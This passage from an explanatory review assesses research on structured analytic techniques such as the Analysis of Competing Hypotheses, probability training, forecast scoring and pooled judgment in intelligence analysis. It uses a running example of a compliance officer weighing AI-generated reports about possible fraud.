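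ACH made no significant difference on the other measures. In both groups, the two probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent, and participants did not always recommend the hypothesis they had just rated more likely. Both groups were also too cautious. After rescaling, their probabilities were on average 13 points from 50 per cent, whereas their own readings of the evidence justified 33 points.

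People using ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence. If a participant thinks an informant is no more reliable than a coin toss, the informant's report should not favour either hypothesis. In the participants' matrices, such a report had about 32 per cent of the effect of a report they considered certain to be true. Three worthless informants could therefore roughly cancel out one completely reliable informant. The researchers did not collect these ratings from the control group, so people may make the same mistake without ACH.

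In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) tested a problem closer to the compliance officer's, in which some of the evidence was redundant. Participants acted as analysts and judged the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using ACH. ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated cues as separate sources, and did so even more often when the researchers made the redundancy more obvious. Karvetski and Mandel think that ACH encourages people to copy their ratings when they see a pattern repeat.

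Participants' probabilities were less coherent after they used ACH, and no more accurate than a control group's. The trial also tested a method based on Bayes' rule, which improved neither accuracy nor the handling of correlated evidence. Putting likelihoods in the matrix may therefore not be enough to help the compliance officer. Her arithmetic would be sounder, but she would still have to notice that nine of her rows came from one model's reading of the same records, and adjust for it.

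### Whether people show the bias without ACH

ACH can reduce confirmation bias only in people who show it. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a case in which the suspect seemed guilty, then let them choose what further evidence to collect. One group learned ACH and the other read about cognitive bias. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him. Both thought his guilt less likely after collecting the evidence, and the two groups' estimates did not differ. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix, and they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100 on average.

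The students may have looked for evidence of innocence because they were training as lawyers, or because the control group had just read about bias. In either case, there was little bias for ACH to remove, so this trial cannot show whether the technique would help someone who strongly favours one answer.

The 2024 paper also contains two new experiments. In one, 161 staff and students at a UK university received a problem with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, each already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. Participants who relied only on supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, while those who relied only on contrary evidence or balanced both kinds would choose B. Some participants saw the information in an ordinary ACH matrix, with hypotheses in columns, some saw it in a matrix with hypotheses in rows, and the rest read it as text.

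Most people who saw hypotheses in rows chose B, while most of those who saw the ACH matrix or the text chose A. The researchers suggest that it is easier to take in everything about one hypothesis by reading along a row than by reading down a column. The layout did not affect how people responded to the credibility of the evidence. Excluding participants whose first answer ruled them out of the comparison, about three-quarters of each group changed their answer when a change in credibility required it.

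The other experiment involved 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets who had not been trained in ACH. Based on the participants' answers to two such problems, the researchers classified 66 per cent as weighing evidence on both sides, 19 per cent as relying on supporting evidence and 15 per cent as relying on contrary evidence. All but one of those who weighed both sides responded correctly to a change in credibility. Only three of the nine who relied on contrary evidence did so, although people using ACH are supposed to count that kind of evidence.

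These analysts and cadets saw the standard ACH layout, with hypotheses in columns. They mostly weighed both sides, although most of the university participants who saw that layout had not. So the layout may matter less to people with an analyst's background, or the two groups may differ in some other way. The compliance officer could easily put her hypotheses in rows, but one experiment with two hypotheses is weak evidence that this would help her.

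The law students and the Dutch participants had no personal stake in the answer and had not spent months defending it. The 2024 experiments also gave participants evidence with every item already rated, and confirmation bias often affects how people rate evidence, as it did with Tolcott's army analysts. These results therefore do not show that analysts are free of confirmation bias at work.

### Two opposing reviews

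Coulthart's *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* is the main review in favour of ACH. Using a random sample drawn from more than 2,000 studies, he concluded that the evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy was moderate to strong. In a 2017 article he wrote that ACH had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reject this verdict, arguing that the existing studies of ACH were small, often lacked a suitable control group and almost never measured accuracy.

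Coulthart also concluded that weighting the evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence that contradicts a hypothesis, and an experiment he ran with 21 graduate students supported this conclusion. ACH scores hypotheses by the evidence that contradicts them, so even his favourable review gives little support to the technique's most distinctive step.

Wilcox and Mandel reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024). They identified seven articles describing six experiments and concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may harm it, although some parts might help. They advised intelligence organisations not to require it. They could draw on the experiments published between 2018 and 2020, which appeared after Coulthart's review and measured accuracy and coherence much more carefully.

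However, some of the evidence against the technique comes from overlapping teams. Mandel helped write this review and also worked on the four-tribe trial, the graffiti trial and the trial with correlated cues. Those trials share several researchers and similar methods, and two of the articles describe the same 50 analysts, so a flaw in the team's approach could affect all of them. Such a flaw would not explain why Whitesmith and Maegherman's team, who worked separately, also found no benefit, or why Cheikes and colleagues found none for participants as a whole.

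The evidence that ACH does harm is weaker than the evidence against a large benefit. In the four-tribe trial, the differences in accuracy and in the probability totals could both have been due to chance. The graffiti trial found only a small loss of reliability. The clearest sign of harm is the loss of coherence in the trial with correlated cues. An unpublished comparison by Wheaton (2014) also found that people who did not use ACH were the most accurate, but Mandel and colleagues thought it was described in too little detail to interpret with confidence.

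### Neat problems and short training

Supporters of ACH can object that these problems are much neater than real ones. In the four-tribe trial, the researchers supplied every hypothesis, stated every probability exactly and told the analysts to assume that the man had been truthful. Mandel and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, but they see no reason to expect a technique that fails on an easy problem to succeed on a harder one.

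One possible reason is that ACH is meant to help when people cannot hold all the evidence in mind, and the four-tribe problem fits on a single page. Also, 16 of the 25 people in the control group drew a matrix without being asked, and 14 of those put the hypotheses in columns, as ACH does. If a matrix improves judgment, it would have helped many people in both groups, so the comparison would understate its benefit. The trial is therefore a better test of ACH's ratings and scoring than of using a matrix.

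Training was brief in every trial for which its length is known. The UK analysts had half a day. Participants in the Iowa trial worked through an emailed tutorial, and those in the graffiti trial saw a one-slide overview followed by instructions at each step. People who practised for months, with feedback on their mistakes, might do better. In the Iowa trial, ACH reduced bias among novices but not among participants with experience in analysis. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that the technique may harm the best analysts' work most, because it draws their attention from the subject to the procedure, but they have not tested this.

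### Large volumes of evidence

The compliance officer has a different reason to doubt that these results apply to her, because the trials used very little data and the US government's Primer recommends ACH for large amounts.

| Trial | People | Hypotheses | Items of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheikes and colleagues | 24 | 3 | 60 |
| Mandel and colleagues | 50 | 4 | 12 |
| Karvetski and Mandel | 227 | 2 | 3 per case |
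| Dhami and colleagues (2024) | 161 and 62 | 2 | 12 per problem |

None of these experiments tested the Primer's claim. The trial with the most evidence used 60 items, mostly single paragraphs, and had the fewest participants. Cheikes and colleagues note that real problems can involve hundreds or thousands of items.

Results from small problems may not carry over to large ones. In her meta-analysis, *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, Whitesmith argues that how strongly the order of evidence affects judgment probably depends on how much information there is and whether people must rely on memory. A matrix might become more useful as a file grows, because it records what the reader thought of an item she saw hours earlier. It also makes gaps easier to see, such as a hypothesis that nobody has tested against the bank statements.

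But some of the errors in these trials could grow with the number of rows. If worthless reports always had 32 per cent of the effect of completely reliable ones, a hundred of them would count as much as 32 reliable reports. Repeated items would add to the problem if people continued to rate them as independent. An analyst can notice that two rows in a 12-row matrix contain the same information in different words, but she is much less likely to notice this among several hundred rows.

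The work also takes time. Participants in the Iowa trial spent up to two hours on 60 items, including any tutorial. At that pace, a matrix with one item from each of the officer's four hundred pages would take more than thirteen hours. She has one day, so she would have to choose which pages to include, and that choice could affect the answer more than the scoring does. The trials did not test how people make this choice, because the researchers had already selected the evidence or limited what participants could collect.

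In 2004, Cheikes and colleagues called for experiments with larger and less reliable sets of evidence. In 2020, Karvetski and Mandel were still suggesting larger sets, more hypotheses and real analysts. To test the technique for overseeing AI, an experiment could give participants several hundred AI-generated reports about a question with a known answer, including duplicates and reports chosen to favour one side. Some participants would use the full technique, some a plain matrix and others their own methods, all with the same amount of time.

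## Trials of other techniques, training and pooled judgment

The trials gave ACH little support, probably in part because of its rule for combining evidence. A technique with a different rule, or none, might do better. Agencies could also teach analysts probability before they start work, or correct and average their estimates afterward. Researchers have tested all of these approaches, but while some studies measured the accuracy of people's judgments, others measured only how good their reasoning looked to a rater.

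### A technique without a fixed order

ACH takes the analyst through eight steps in sequence. TRACE, short for "trackable reasoning and analysis for crowdsourcing and evaluation", is a web-based technique that lets people choose their own order. In *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning*, Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2021) compared TRACE with a typical fixed-order technique and with unaided reasoning. The participants were online workers in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers registered their plan in advance and scored the quality of people's reasoning with a codebook and a key for each problem. TRACE users scored higher than either of the other groups.

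The fixed sequence may therefore be part of the trouble with techniques such as ACH. However, the experiment compared whole packages, so it can't show which features of TRACE helped. Dhami and colleagues object that TRACE's designers built in elements of ACH without questioning whether they were useful. A fault in one control condition also let a few people add comments to the source document, which affected 36 responses to one problem and four to another.

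A high score for reasoning does not mean the conclusion was correct. A rater who values alternative hypotheses will favor a tool that prompts people to list them, even if those people then choose the wrong one. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point to the same problem in the official standards for US intelligence reports. The standards rest on the assumptions that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that reviewers can apply them consistently.

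Heuer took the opposite view in a 2009 lecture, arguing that the quality of analysis is a better test of a technique than accuracy. He said that circumstances change after an analyst writes, and that a probability is hard to call right or wrong. He was right about single cases, since one outcome cannot show whether an estimate of 70 per cent was accurate, but a few hundred outcomes can show whether such estimates are well calibrated. The compliance officer needs accuracy in any case, because approving a fraudulent payment loses money even if her report is well argued.

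### Brainstorming and devil's advocacy

Brainstorming and devil's advocacy have a better experimental record than ACH, but their value depends on how people use them.

Psychologists test group brainstorming by comparing a group with an equal number of people who work alone and then combine their lists, deleting duplicates. The people working alone come up with more ideas, partly because only one person can speak at a time in a meeting. Coulthart likewise found, in a review of structured techniques and in his own experiment with graduate students, that face-to-face collaboration reduces creativity. These results support asking several people for ideas separately rather than having them brainstorm as a group.

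Such studies measure the number and quality of ideas, not the accuracy of the final judgment. More ideas can still matter a great deal. The officer's matrix had no column for the possibility that a manager secretly owns the supplier and overcharges for real goods. Three colleagues who each listed explanations separately would be more likely than the officer alone to include that one.

Experiments on devil's advocacy have come closer to testing judgment itself. Some measure how accurately people predict an outcome after a critic has attacked their assumptions. Others give each member of a team some facts that nobody else has, so the team can identify the best option only by pooling them. Coulthart concluded that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis.

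A colleague who objects unprompted gives the officer some evidence that something is wrong, because he would be less likely to object to a sound conclusion. An assigned critic would object whatever the evidence, so the objection itself has a likelihood ratio of one, and only the facts behind it can help. An assigned critic is also easier to dismiss as someone doing a job.

*The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) compared like-minded teams, teams whose members started with different views, and people who worked alone. Bias was stronger in the like-minded teams, while it fell substantially in the mixed teams and among people who worked alone. Disagreement seems to have spared the mixed teams the added bias that discussion caused in like-minded teams, without making them clearly less biased than individuals. The study measured bias, so it does not show whether disagreement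 made anyone more accurate.

### Teaching probability by counting cases

Most training for analysts warns them about biases. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) tested a short tutorial that instead taught them to calculate probabilities using counts of cases (natural frequencies) rather than percentages.

A well-known medical problem shows the difference. One per cent of women who attend routine breast screening at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of those with cancer and 9.6 per cent of those without it. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? When a researcher named Eddy asked 100 physicians this question, 95 gave answers about ten times too high.

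The problem becomes easier if the reader imagines 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and eight of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So eight of the about 103 women who test positive have cancer, or just under 8 per cent. Mandel's tutorial taught analysts to draw these groups as branches of a diagram called a natural sampling tree.

He tested 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school on eight problems before the tutorial and eight matching ones immediately after it. In each problem, a person belonged to one of two equally large groups. The trainees learned whether the person had a certain attribute, such as being a smoker, and how common it was in each group. They then gave the probability that the person belonged to each group and chose one of the groups.

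People often mistake the frequency of an attribute in a group for the probability that a case with the attribute belongs to that group. If 42 per cent of Group A and 2 per cent of Group B have the attribute, this mistake gives probabilities of 42 and 2 per cent, which add up to 44. The correct probabilities are 95 and 5 per cent, because 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.02) = 0.95. On problems where the mistake would make the total too low, the trainees' two probabilities added up to 83 per cent on average before the tutorial and 95 per cent after.

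The tutorial also made the trainees' choices more consistent with their own probability ratings. The share who chose the group they had just rated more probable in every one of the eight problems rose from 53 to 83 per cent. This measures coherence rather than accuracy, since a trainee can rate the wrong group more probable and then choose it. The trainees' probabilities also moved closer to the correct ones, especially where their errors had been largest.

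The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could be due to practice, as the later problems used the same numbers with new labels in a different order. The groups in the problems were always equally large, so the test did not show whether trainees would remember to use base rates, which most ACH users in the four-tribe trial left out. Mandel also notes that analysts seldom receive evidence with exact percentages.

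Other studies suggest that the skill lasts. Mandel describes three experiments in which Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught people for one or two hours. Those who learned with natural frequencies did as well five weeks later (three months in one experiment) as they had right after the lesson. Those who learned Bayes' rule as a formula had lost much of their improvement by then.

Natural frequencies also help when there is more than one piece of evidence. In *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, students solved 54 per cent of problems with two medical tests when the information was given as natural frequencies and 7 per cent when it was given as probabilities. Highlighting the relevant branches of the tree diagram raised the figure to 67 per cent. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports a similar pattern for training. People who had learned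 to put probabilities into Bayes' rule solved two harder problems 18 and 22 per cent of the time, compared with 1 and 6 per cent for untrained people. People who had learned with natural frequencies did better than both groups.

Counting becomes awkward with a long list of evidence. In the four-tribe problem, only about 56 people in a population of ten million would match all twelve cues, about 26 of them Conda and 17 Dengo. Those numbers give the right answer, but few people would work them out by hand.

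A computer can do the arithmetic. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes an online system in which groups record what they know as a causal Bayesian network, a map of how one thing makes another more or less probable. Such a map can also represent dependent evidence. The officer could draw arrows from one possible cause, "the model misread the records", to all nine favourable reports. The reports would then no longer count as nine independent findings in the calculation, but only if she had thought of the common cause herself.

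### Training in the forecasting tournaments

Research teams from five universities competed in the IARPA tournament that Moore and colleagues analysed. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the teams could use any mix of strategies to predict hundreds of events between 2011 and 2015. One typical question, given in *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, was whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before May 10, 2014.

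The Good Judgment Project won the first two rounds. According to *Compromising improves forecasting*, the researchers assigned the project's forecasters to different forms of training, teamwork and skill tracking. The training was much simpler than ACH. Mandel describes it as directives and rules of thumb for avoiding common mistakes, such as answering "fifty-fifty" when deeply unsure. He cites results by Mellers and colleagues showing that the training made forecasts more accurate.

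The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80 per cent chance, and therefore a 20 per cent chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is

(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08

A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 1.28 if it does not happen. Lower scores are better, and an answer of 50 per cent always scores 0.5. The rule rewards honesty about uncertainty. If such events happen 80 per cent of the time, a forecaster who says 80 per cent will average 0.32, while one who says 100 per cent will average 0.40.

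This is better evidence for training than Mandel's tutorial provides, because it concerns real events whose outcomes nobody could look up in advance. But the conditions were unusually favourable, since the forecasters were volunteers and every question had a clear answer by a set date. The officer may never learn whether a payment she approved was fraudulent, so she would have few scores to learn from. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* rejects the idea that any structured technique must be better than none, but it also warns that the alternatives may work less well in practice than in a tournament.

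### Correcting probabilities that do not add up

Analysts in the four-tribe trial gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100 per cent. A statistician can correct this afterwards without knowing anything about the case. Mandel and colleagues illustrate the method with an analyst who gives four hypotheses probabilities of .2, .3, .4 and .3. Exactly one of the hypotheses must be true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

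1. Add up the probabilities. The total is 1.2, which is 0.2 too high.
2. Divide the excess by the number of hypotheses: 0.2 / 4 = 0.05.
3. Subtract the result from each probability. The corrected figures are .15, .25, .35 and .25, which add up to 1.

This is the coherent set of figures closest to the analyst's own, at a straight-line distance of √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.10. If subtraction would make a probability negative, a slightly longer calculation keeps it at zero and adjusts the others.

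There is a mathematical reason to expect the correction to help. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* cites proofs that, under reasonable measures of accuracy, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever turns out to be true. In the example, the analyst's Brier score falls from 0.98 to 0.97 if the first hypothesis is true, and from 0.58 to 0.57 if the third is. The gain is 0.01 whichever of the four hypotheses is true. It equals the square of the distance between the original and corrected probabilities, so doubling the excess would quadruple the gain.

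The gain here is small and does not appear on every measure. If these four figures were answers to the four-tribe problem, they would differ from the correct probabilities by an average of 8.5 percentage points both before and after the correction. The correction also leaves the order of the hypotheses unchanged, so an analyst who ranked the wrong one first will still have it first.

The real analysts' probabilities were much less coherent than those in the example, and the correction improved them much more. It reduced their average error from 23 to 15 percentage points, or by 35 per cent. An easier method, dividing each probability by the total, reduced the error to 13 points. This method would turn .2, .3, .4 and .3 into about .17, .25, .33 and .25, keeping the original odds between the hypotheses.

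Much of this improvement did not depend on the analysts' knowledge. Mandel and colleagues also applied the same correction to randomly generated probabilities, and it reduced the average error by a similar proportion, from 33 to 21 points. Even after correction by subtraction, the analysts' average error of 15 points was slightly worse than the 13.5 points they would have got by answering 25 per cent every time.

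For a stricter comparison, the researchers shuffled each analyst's own figures among the four tribes. The shuffled answers had an average error of 16 points, compared with 13 for the real ones. The analysts therefore knew only a little about which tribes were more likely.

### Averaging separate judgments

Pooling means combining several people's separate judgments using a statistical rule, such as the average. When Mandel and colleagues averaged the corrected judgments of all 50 analysts, the error fell to 9 points, 61 per cent below the original 23.

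An organisation could get most of this benefit with far fewer than 50 analysts. The researchers drew many random groups of different sizes from the sample. Groups of two were accurate more often than single analysts, and groups of three more often than groups of two, but each additional member after that brought no significant gain. Earlier studies also found that two to five judges provide most of the benefit.

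Mandel and colleagues warn against attributing the whole reduction in error to the wisdom of crowds, because averaging random answers reduced error by a similar amount. Averaging evens out extreme guesses even when the people making them know nothing. The average of many random answers gives each tribe about 25 per cent. That answer has an error of 13.5 points, about 59 per cent below the 33 points for a single uncorrected random answer.

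Two results do show that the analysts contributed knowledge. Their pooled error of 9 points was well below 13.5. As the groups grew larger, the analysts' averages also ranked the tribes more accurately, while averages of random answers did not. The better ranking may be more useful than the lower error to an overseer who has to decide which explanation to investigate first.

The researchers also tried giving more weight to analysts whose probabilities were more coherent. Someone who gave each of the four tribes 50 per cent, for a total of 200, received only about 8 per cent of the weight of a perfectly coherent person. This weighting did slightly worse than a plain average. It had worked well in an earlier study of general-knowledge questions, perhaps because people who gave incoherent answers there also knew fewer of the facts. In the four-tribe problem everyone had the same facts, and correcting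 the totals may already have provided most of the benefit.

Evidence from real intelligence work is less certain. US agencies run a classified prediction market, in which analysts forecast events and can see the group's combined estimate. Mandel and colleagues cite a study by Stastny and Lehner in which the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than conventional analysis of the same questions. Mandel (2019) later advised readers to be "somewhat skeptical" about whether the market had done better and whether pooling was the reason. He had urged agencies to try pooling, so he had no obvious motive to play down the result.

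Karvetski and colleagues averaged people's judgments in their trial with correlated cues, and Karvetski and Mandel report that the averages were more accurate before people used ACH than after. The difference grew with group size. That is what one would expect if ACH pushed people towards the same mistakes, because averaging over a larger group cancels out individual errors but not shared ones.

The officer would face this limit if she asked two colleagues to read the same nine favourable reports and averaged their estimates with her own. If one colleague misread a table, averaging would reduce the effect of that error. If the AI system had misread the payment records, all three people could be wrong in the same direction. She would do better to have one colleague start from the bank statements and the other from the warehouse logs, and to collect their estimates before they talked.

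## What intelligence agencies' records and surveys show

Trials of structured techniques last a few hours and mostly use invented problems. Intelligence agencies have taught the techniques for years, so their finished reports, surveys of their analysts and records of their forecasts can show what happens in ordinary work. But these analysts were not randomly assigned to techniques, so it is harder to tell what caused a difference.

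### The techniques in finished reports

Artner and colleagues read 63 US intelligence reports and looked for open use of a structured technique.

| Reports | Number read | Used a technique openly | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), assumptions check, Team A/Team B, indicators |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), "what if" exercise, indicators |
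| Defense Intelligence Agency and CIA papers, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |

Only 18 of the 63 used a technique openly, and two of those confined it to a box or an appendix. Ten of the 18 used alternative scenarios, which describe several ways a situation could develop. In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups argue for opposing hypotheses. Indicators are observable signs that one outcome is becoming more likely.

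Artner and colleagues did not report finding ACH in any of the 63 reports. Analysts may have used it without mentioning it, but the researchers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, because almost all of them included a note on the analysts' methods. The researchers chose long reports partly because they expected to find structured techniques in them, so short reports probably use these techniques even less.

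Reports that used a technique generally covered a broader range of outcomes than those that did not, which tended to describe one future in which current trends continued. They also separated assumptions from conclusions somewhat better.

The techniques may not have caused these differences. A scenario exercise consists of describing several outcomes, so a report based on one will cover several almost by definition. Analysts also usually decide when to use a technique, and those who used one may have had more time or a less predictable subject. All the reports that used a technique dealt mainly with future events, whereas some of the others dealt with past or present facts, for which a list of possible futures would make little sense. The reviewers could see which reports used a technique when they judged quality. Some National Intelligence Council papers also briefly discussed alternative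 outcomes without using any technique.

The review also did not measure accuracy. An analyst who describes four possible futures is more likely to include the right one than an analyst who describes only one. But readers also need to know how likely each future is, and not all of the reports included that.

The compliance officer is asking about a past event, whether someone stole the money. Artner and colleagues call a factual question of this kind a puzzle, and no report in their sample used a technique to solve one. They suggested that researchers study puzzles that agencies could not solve at the time but later could, such as the capabilities of a secret weapon that was afterwards used in battle. Researchers could then check whether a technique had helped analysts find the right answer when most people believed something else. Artner and colleagues published their review in January 2017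 as a pilot for larger studies, not as a verdict on the techniques.

### Who uses the techniques

Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency for *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. One in three said they never used structured analytic techniques. Use was most strongly related to training, with a Cramér's V of 0.41 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1. It was less strongly related to whether analysts thought the techniques were valuable (0.23). Training may encourage use, but analysts who already like the techniques may seek out training.

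Coulthart found no significant relation between time pressure and use of the techniques (p = 0.74). This seems to conflict with the interviews by Artner and colleagues, in which almost everyone said that many analysts find the techniques too slow, especially for reports with short deadlines. Both findings could be right if nearly all analysts are short of time, because time pressure could then discourage everyone without explaining why only some use the techniques. Coulthart's survey of 80 people could also have missed a weak relation. Advocates told the interviewers that using a technique early saves time later, when colleagues edit and approve the report.

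Analysts who do not use a formal technique may still think carefully. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2019 survey of 113 UK analysts, who reported how often they used particular strategies at six stages of their work. Trainers and managers had classified each strategy as deliberative or intuitive, but the analysts did not know this. The analysts reported using deliberative strategies more often than intuitive ones when establishing what the customer wanted, processing data and communicating conclusions. They reported using both equally often when planning, obtaining data and interpreting results.

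ACH is supposed to help analysts interpret results, and the survey suggests there is some room for a technique to help at that stage. But people do not always describe their own thinking accurately, as the stock market analysts showed. The UK analysts' answers also varied little with their experience, skill or training. Dhami and Careless (2021), who ran the survey, later argued that official guidance and training in structured techniques might not be enough to improve analysis, partly because the techniques lack a basis in evidence.

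"Using structured techniques" also means different things in different countries. *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations* (Borg and Gustafson, 2025) compared teaching in several NATO countries. It found that Americans treat the techniques as separate tools, while Europeans tend to teach them as parts of one method. Within Europe, younger analysts who learned the techniques from the start of their careers see more value in a method based on social science than older colleagues do. Borg and Gustafson argue that research which ignores these differences gives a distorted picture of whether the techniques work.

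That is a reasonable objection to judging all structured techniques by trials of ACH alone, but the evidence for the combined approach is weaker. In *Reduced analytic uncertainty*, Borg (2022) studied analysts who repeatedly used several linked techniques during a project. They said this made their work more rigorous and helped them assess uncertainty better, and they still reported benefits years after training. They also felt more confident in their main judgments, but Slovic's handicappers became more confident too, without becoming more accurate on average. Gustafson supervised Borg's thesis, so the 2025 article is not independent support for it.

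Borg also found that an agency's culture strongly affected whether analysts used the techniques, and that without support from leaders only a dedicated few did. Some specialists think strict use is the wrong goal. In *Expert Panel Synthesis*, from the University of Melbourne's Hunt Lab, they recommend "right sized rigor", meaning enough care for the question at hand, and advise against simply telling analysts to apply structured techniques with more discipline.

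### How accurate agency forecasts are

US agencies grade the methods behind their reports, but *Assessing estimative accuracy* (2014) notes that they had never systematically checked whether their estimates were right. They investigated notable failures, but this doesn't show how often analysts succeed.

One Canadian unit did keep the necessary records. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two outside experts later determined what had happened.

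In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent. Mandel and Barnes also calculated a Brier score, using a version that squares only the error for the event itself. A forecast of 50 per cent then always scores 0.25, half as much as in the version used earlier for the forecasting tournaments. The average splits into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

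0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall frequency of the forecast events as the probability. Discrimination is the improvement from giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Calibration error is the penalty for giving probabilities that differ from how often the events happen. The analysts' discrimination was 0.182 and the uncertainty was 0.240, so discrimination removed 76 per cent of the uncertainty. The best political experts in Tetlock's research managed about 20 per cent, although they answered different questions.

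The analysts were also underconfident, unlike the handicappers and Oskamp's psychologists. Events they considered likely happened more often than they predicted, and those they considered unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious when managers and government officials will question their work, but they did not test this explanation.

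The researchers corrected much of the underconfidence afterwards by raising the odds in each forecast to the power of 2.2. For example, a forecast of 75 per cent has odds of 3 to 1. Raising 3 to that power gives odds of about 11 to 1, or 92 per cent, which rounds to nine chances in ten on the unit's scale. Correcting and rounding every forecast in this way reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The researchers chose the power of 2.2 to fit these same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones. They warn other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own records, because it would make overconfident analysts' forecasts worse.

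These results reflect well on the analysts, but they are not evidence for structured techniques, because Mandel and Barnes did not compare forecasts made with and without them. The unit required several useful habits. Analysts decided which of their judgments were forecasts and put numbers on most of them, and managers reviewed the results. Analysts also consulted other experts, so each forecast was partly a group effort. The study cannot show which of these practices made the forecasts accurate.

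It also left out many judgments. The reports contained 3,881, but a quarter of these explained past or current events and 15 per cent were predictions that depended on another event happening first. Of the remaining 2,315 forecasts, some had no number and others were too vague to score. Mandel and Barnes checked whether leaving these forecasts out mattered by including the vague outcomes with partial scores, and separately by treating forecasts without numbers as 50 per cent. The average score rose only to 0.090 in the first check and 0.097 in the second. But they did not score the explanatory judgments, which are the kind the officer must make about a series of past payments.

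A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), examined 3,622 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely". The researchers could translate 2,013 of them into numbers, but the other 44 per cent were too imprecise. The translated forecasts were also accurate and underconfident, and the researchers found no sign that accuracy was high mainly because the questions were easy.

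Forecasts also lose substantial accuracy if readers rely on their own interpretation of imprecise words, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), a review of about a decade of this Canadian research. Mandel and Irwin recommend that agencies use numbers and track their results, which most do not. The practice may be hard to change. A practitioner who had written and edited thousands of assessments told readers of The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that very few used the official US scale for expressing probability.

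The lack of numbers also makes it harder to compare methods. To compare the US agencies' prediction market with conventional reports, researchers had people read the reports and estimate the probabilities the reports implied. The commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate…* notes that these estimates closely matched the readers' personal forecasts, so the comparison may have measured the readers' opinions as much as the reports. The readers' personal forecasts, updated after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market's.

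### Do the techniques help colleagues and reviewers?

Practitioners value structured techniques for reasons that accuracy tests do not measure. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), a summary of Heuer and Pherson's handbook, describes structured analysis as a way to make private thinking visible so that others can build on it and criticise it. An analyst who uses a technique leaves an audit trail, a record of how she reached her conclusion. Colleagues can use it to find where they disagree, and reviewers to find mistakes.

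In most ACH trials people worked alone, so those trials could have missed such benefits. For example, a matrix might not make the officer's own judgment more accurate, but her supervisor might read it and notice that nine rows came from one model, which could improve the final decision.

The evidence that structured techniques leave an audit trail is mixed. One CIA assessment listed four assumptions behind a widely held view, gave the evidence for and against each, and discussed what would follow if each was wrong, so a reader could challenge any of them. But most of the scenario papers from 2013 did not explain how the analysts had developed the scenarios. One did not make clear whether the scenarios came from the foreign government or from the analysts' guesses about what it was thinking. A written record can also mislead, as in the four-tribe trial, where some analysts reached conclusions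 that did not match their own matrices.

There is less evidence that the techniques expose disagreement. The CIA assessment with four assumptions recorded dissenting views about them. The assessment based on a Team A/Team B exercise set out two opposing hypotheses, but readers could not tell whether any analysts held them or had been assigned them. These are only two documents, and neither shows whether the analysts would have disagreed as openly without a technique.

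The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes research in which Marcoci and colleagues asked people to rate intelligence reports against the official US standards. Individual raters were unreliable, and a dependable rating required at least three people. The officer's supervisor might therefore miss a fault even with a clear record to read. The research did not test whether a structured technique makes a report easier to review.

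A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant errors in several analyses, give some reviewers a matrix or a list of assumptions and others an ordinary report, and count how many errors each group found in the same time. The reviewers would also have to resemble the real readers. Artner and colleagues doubt that senior officials will often have the time or inclination to trace the logic behind several possible outcomes.

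### Generative AI in the agencies

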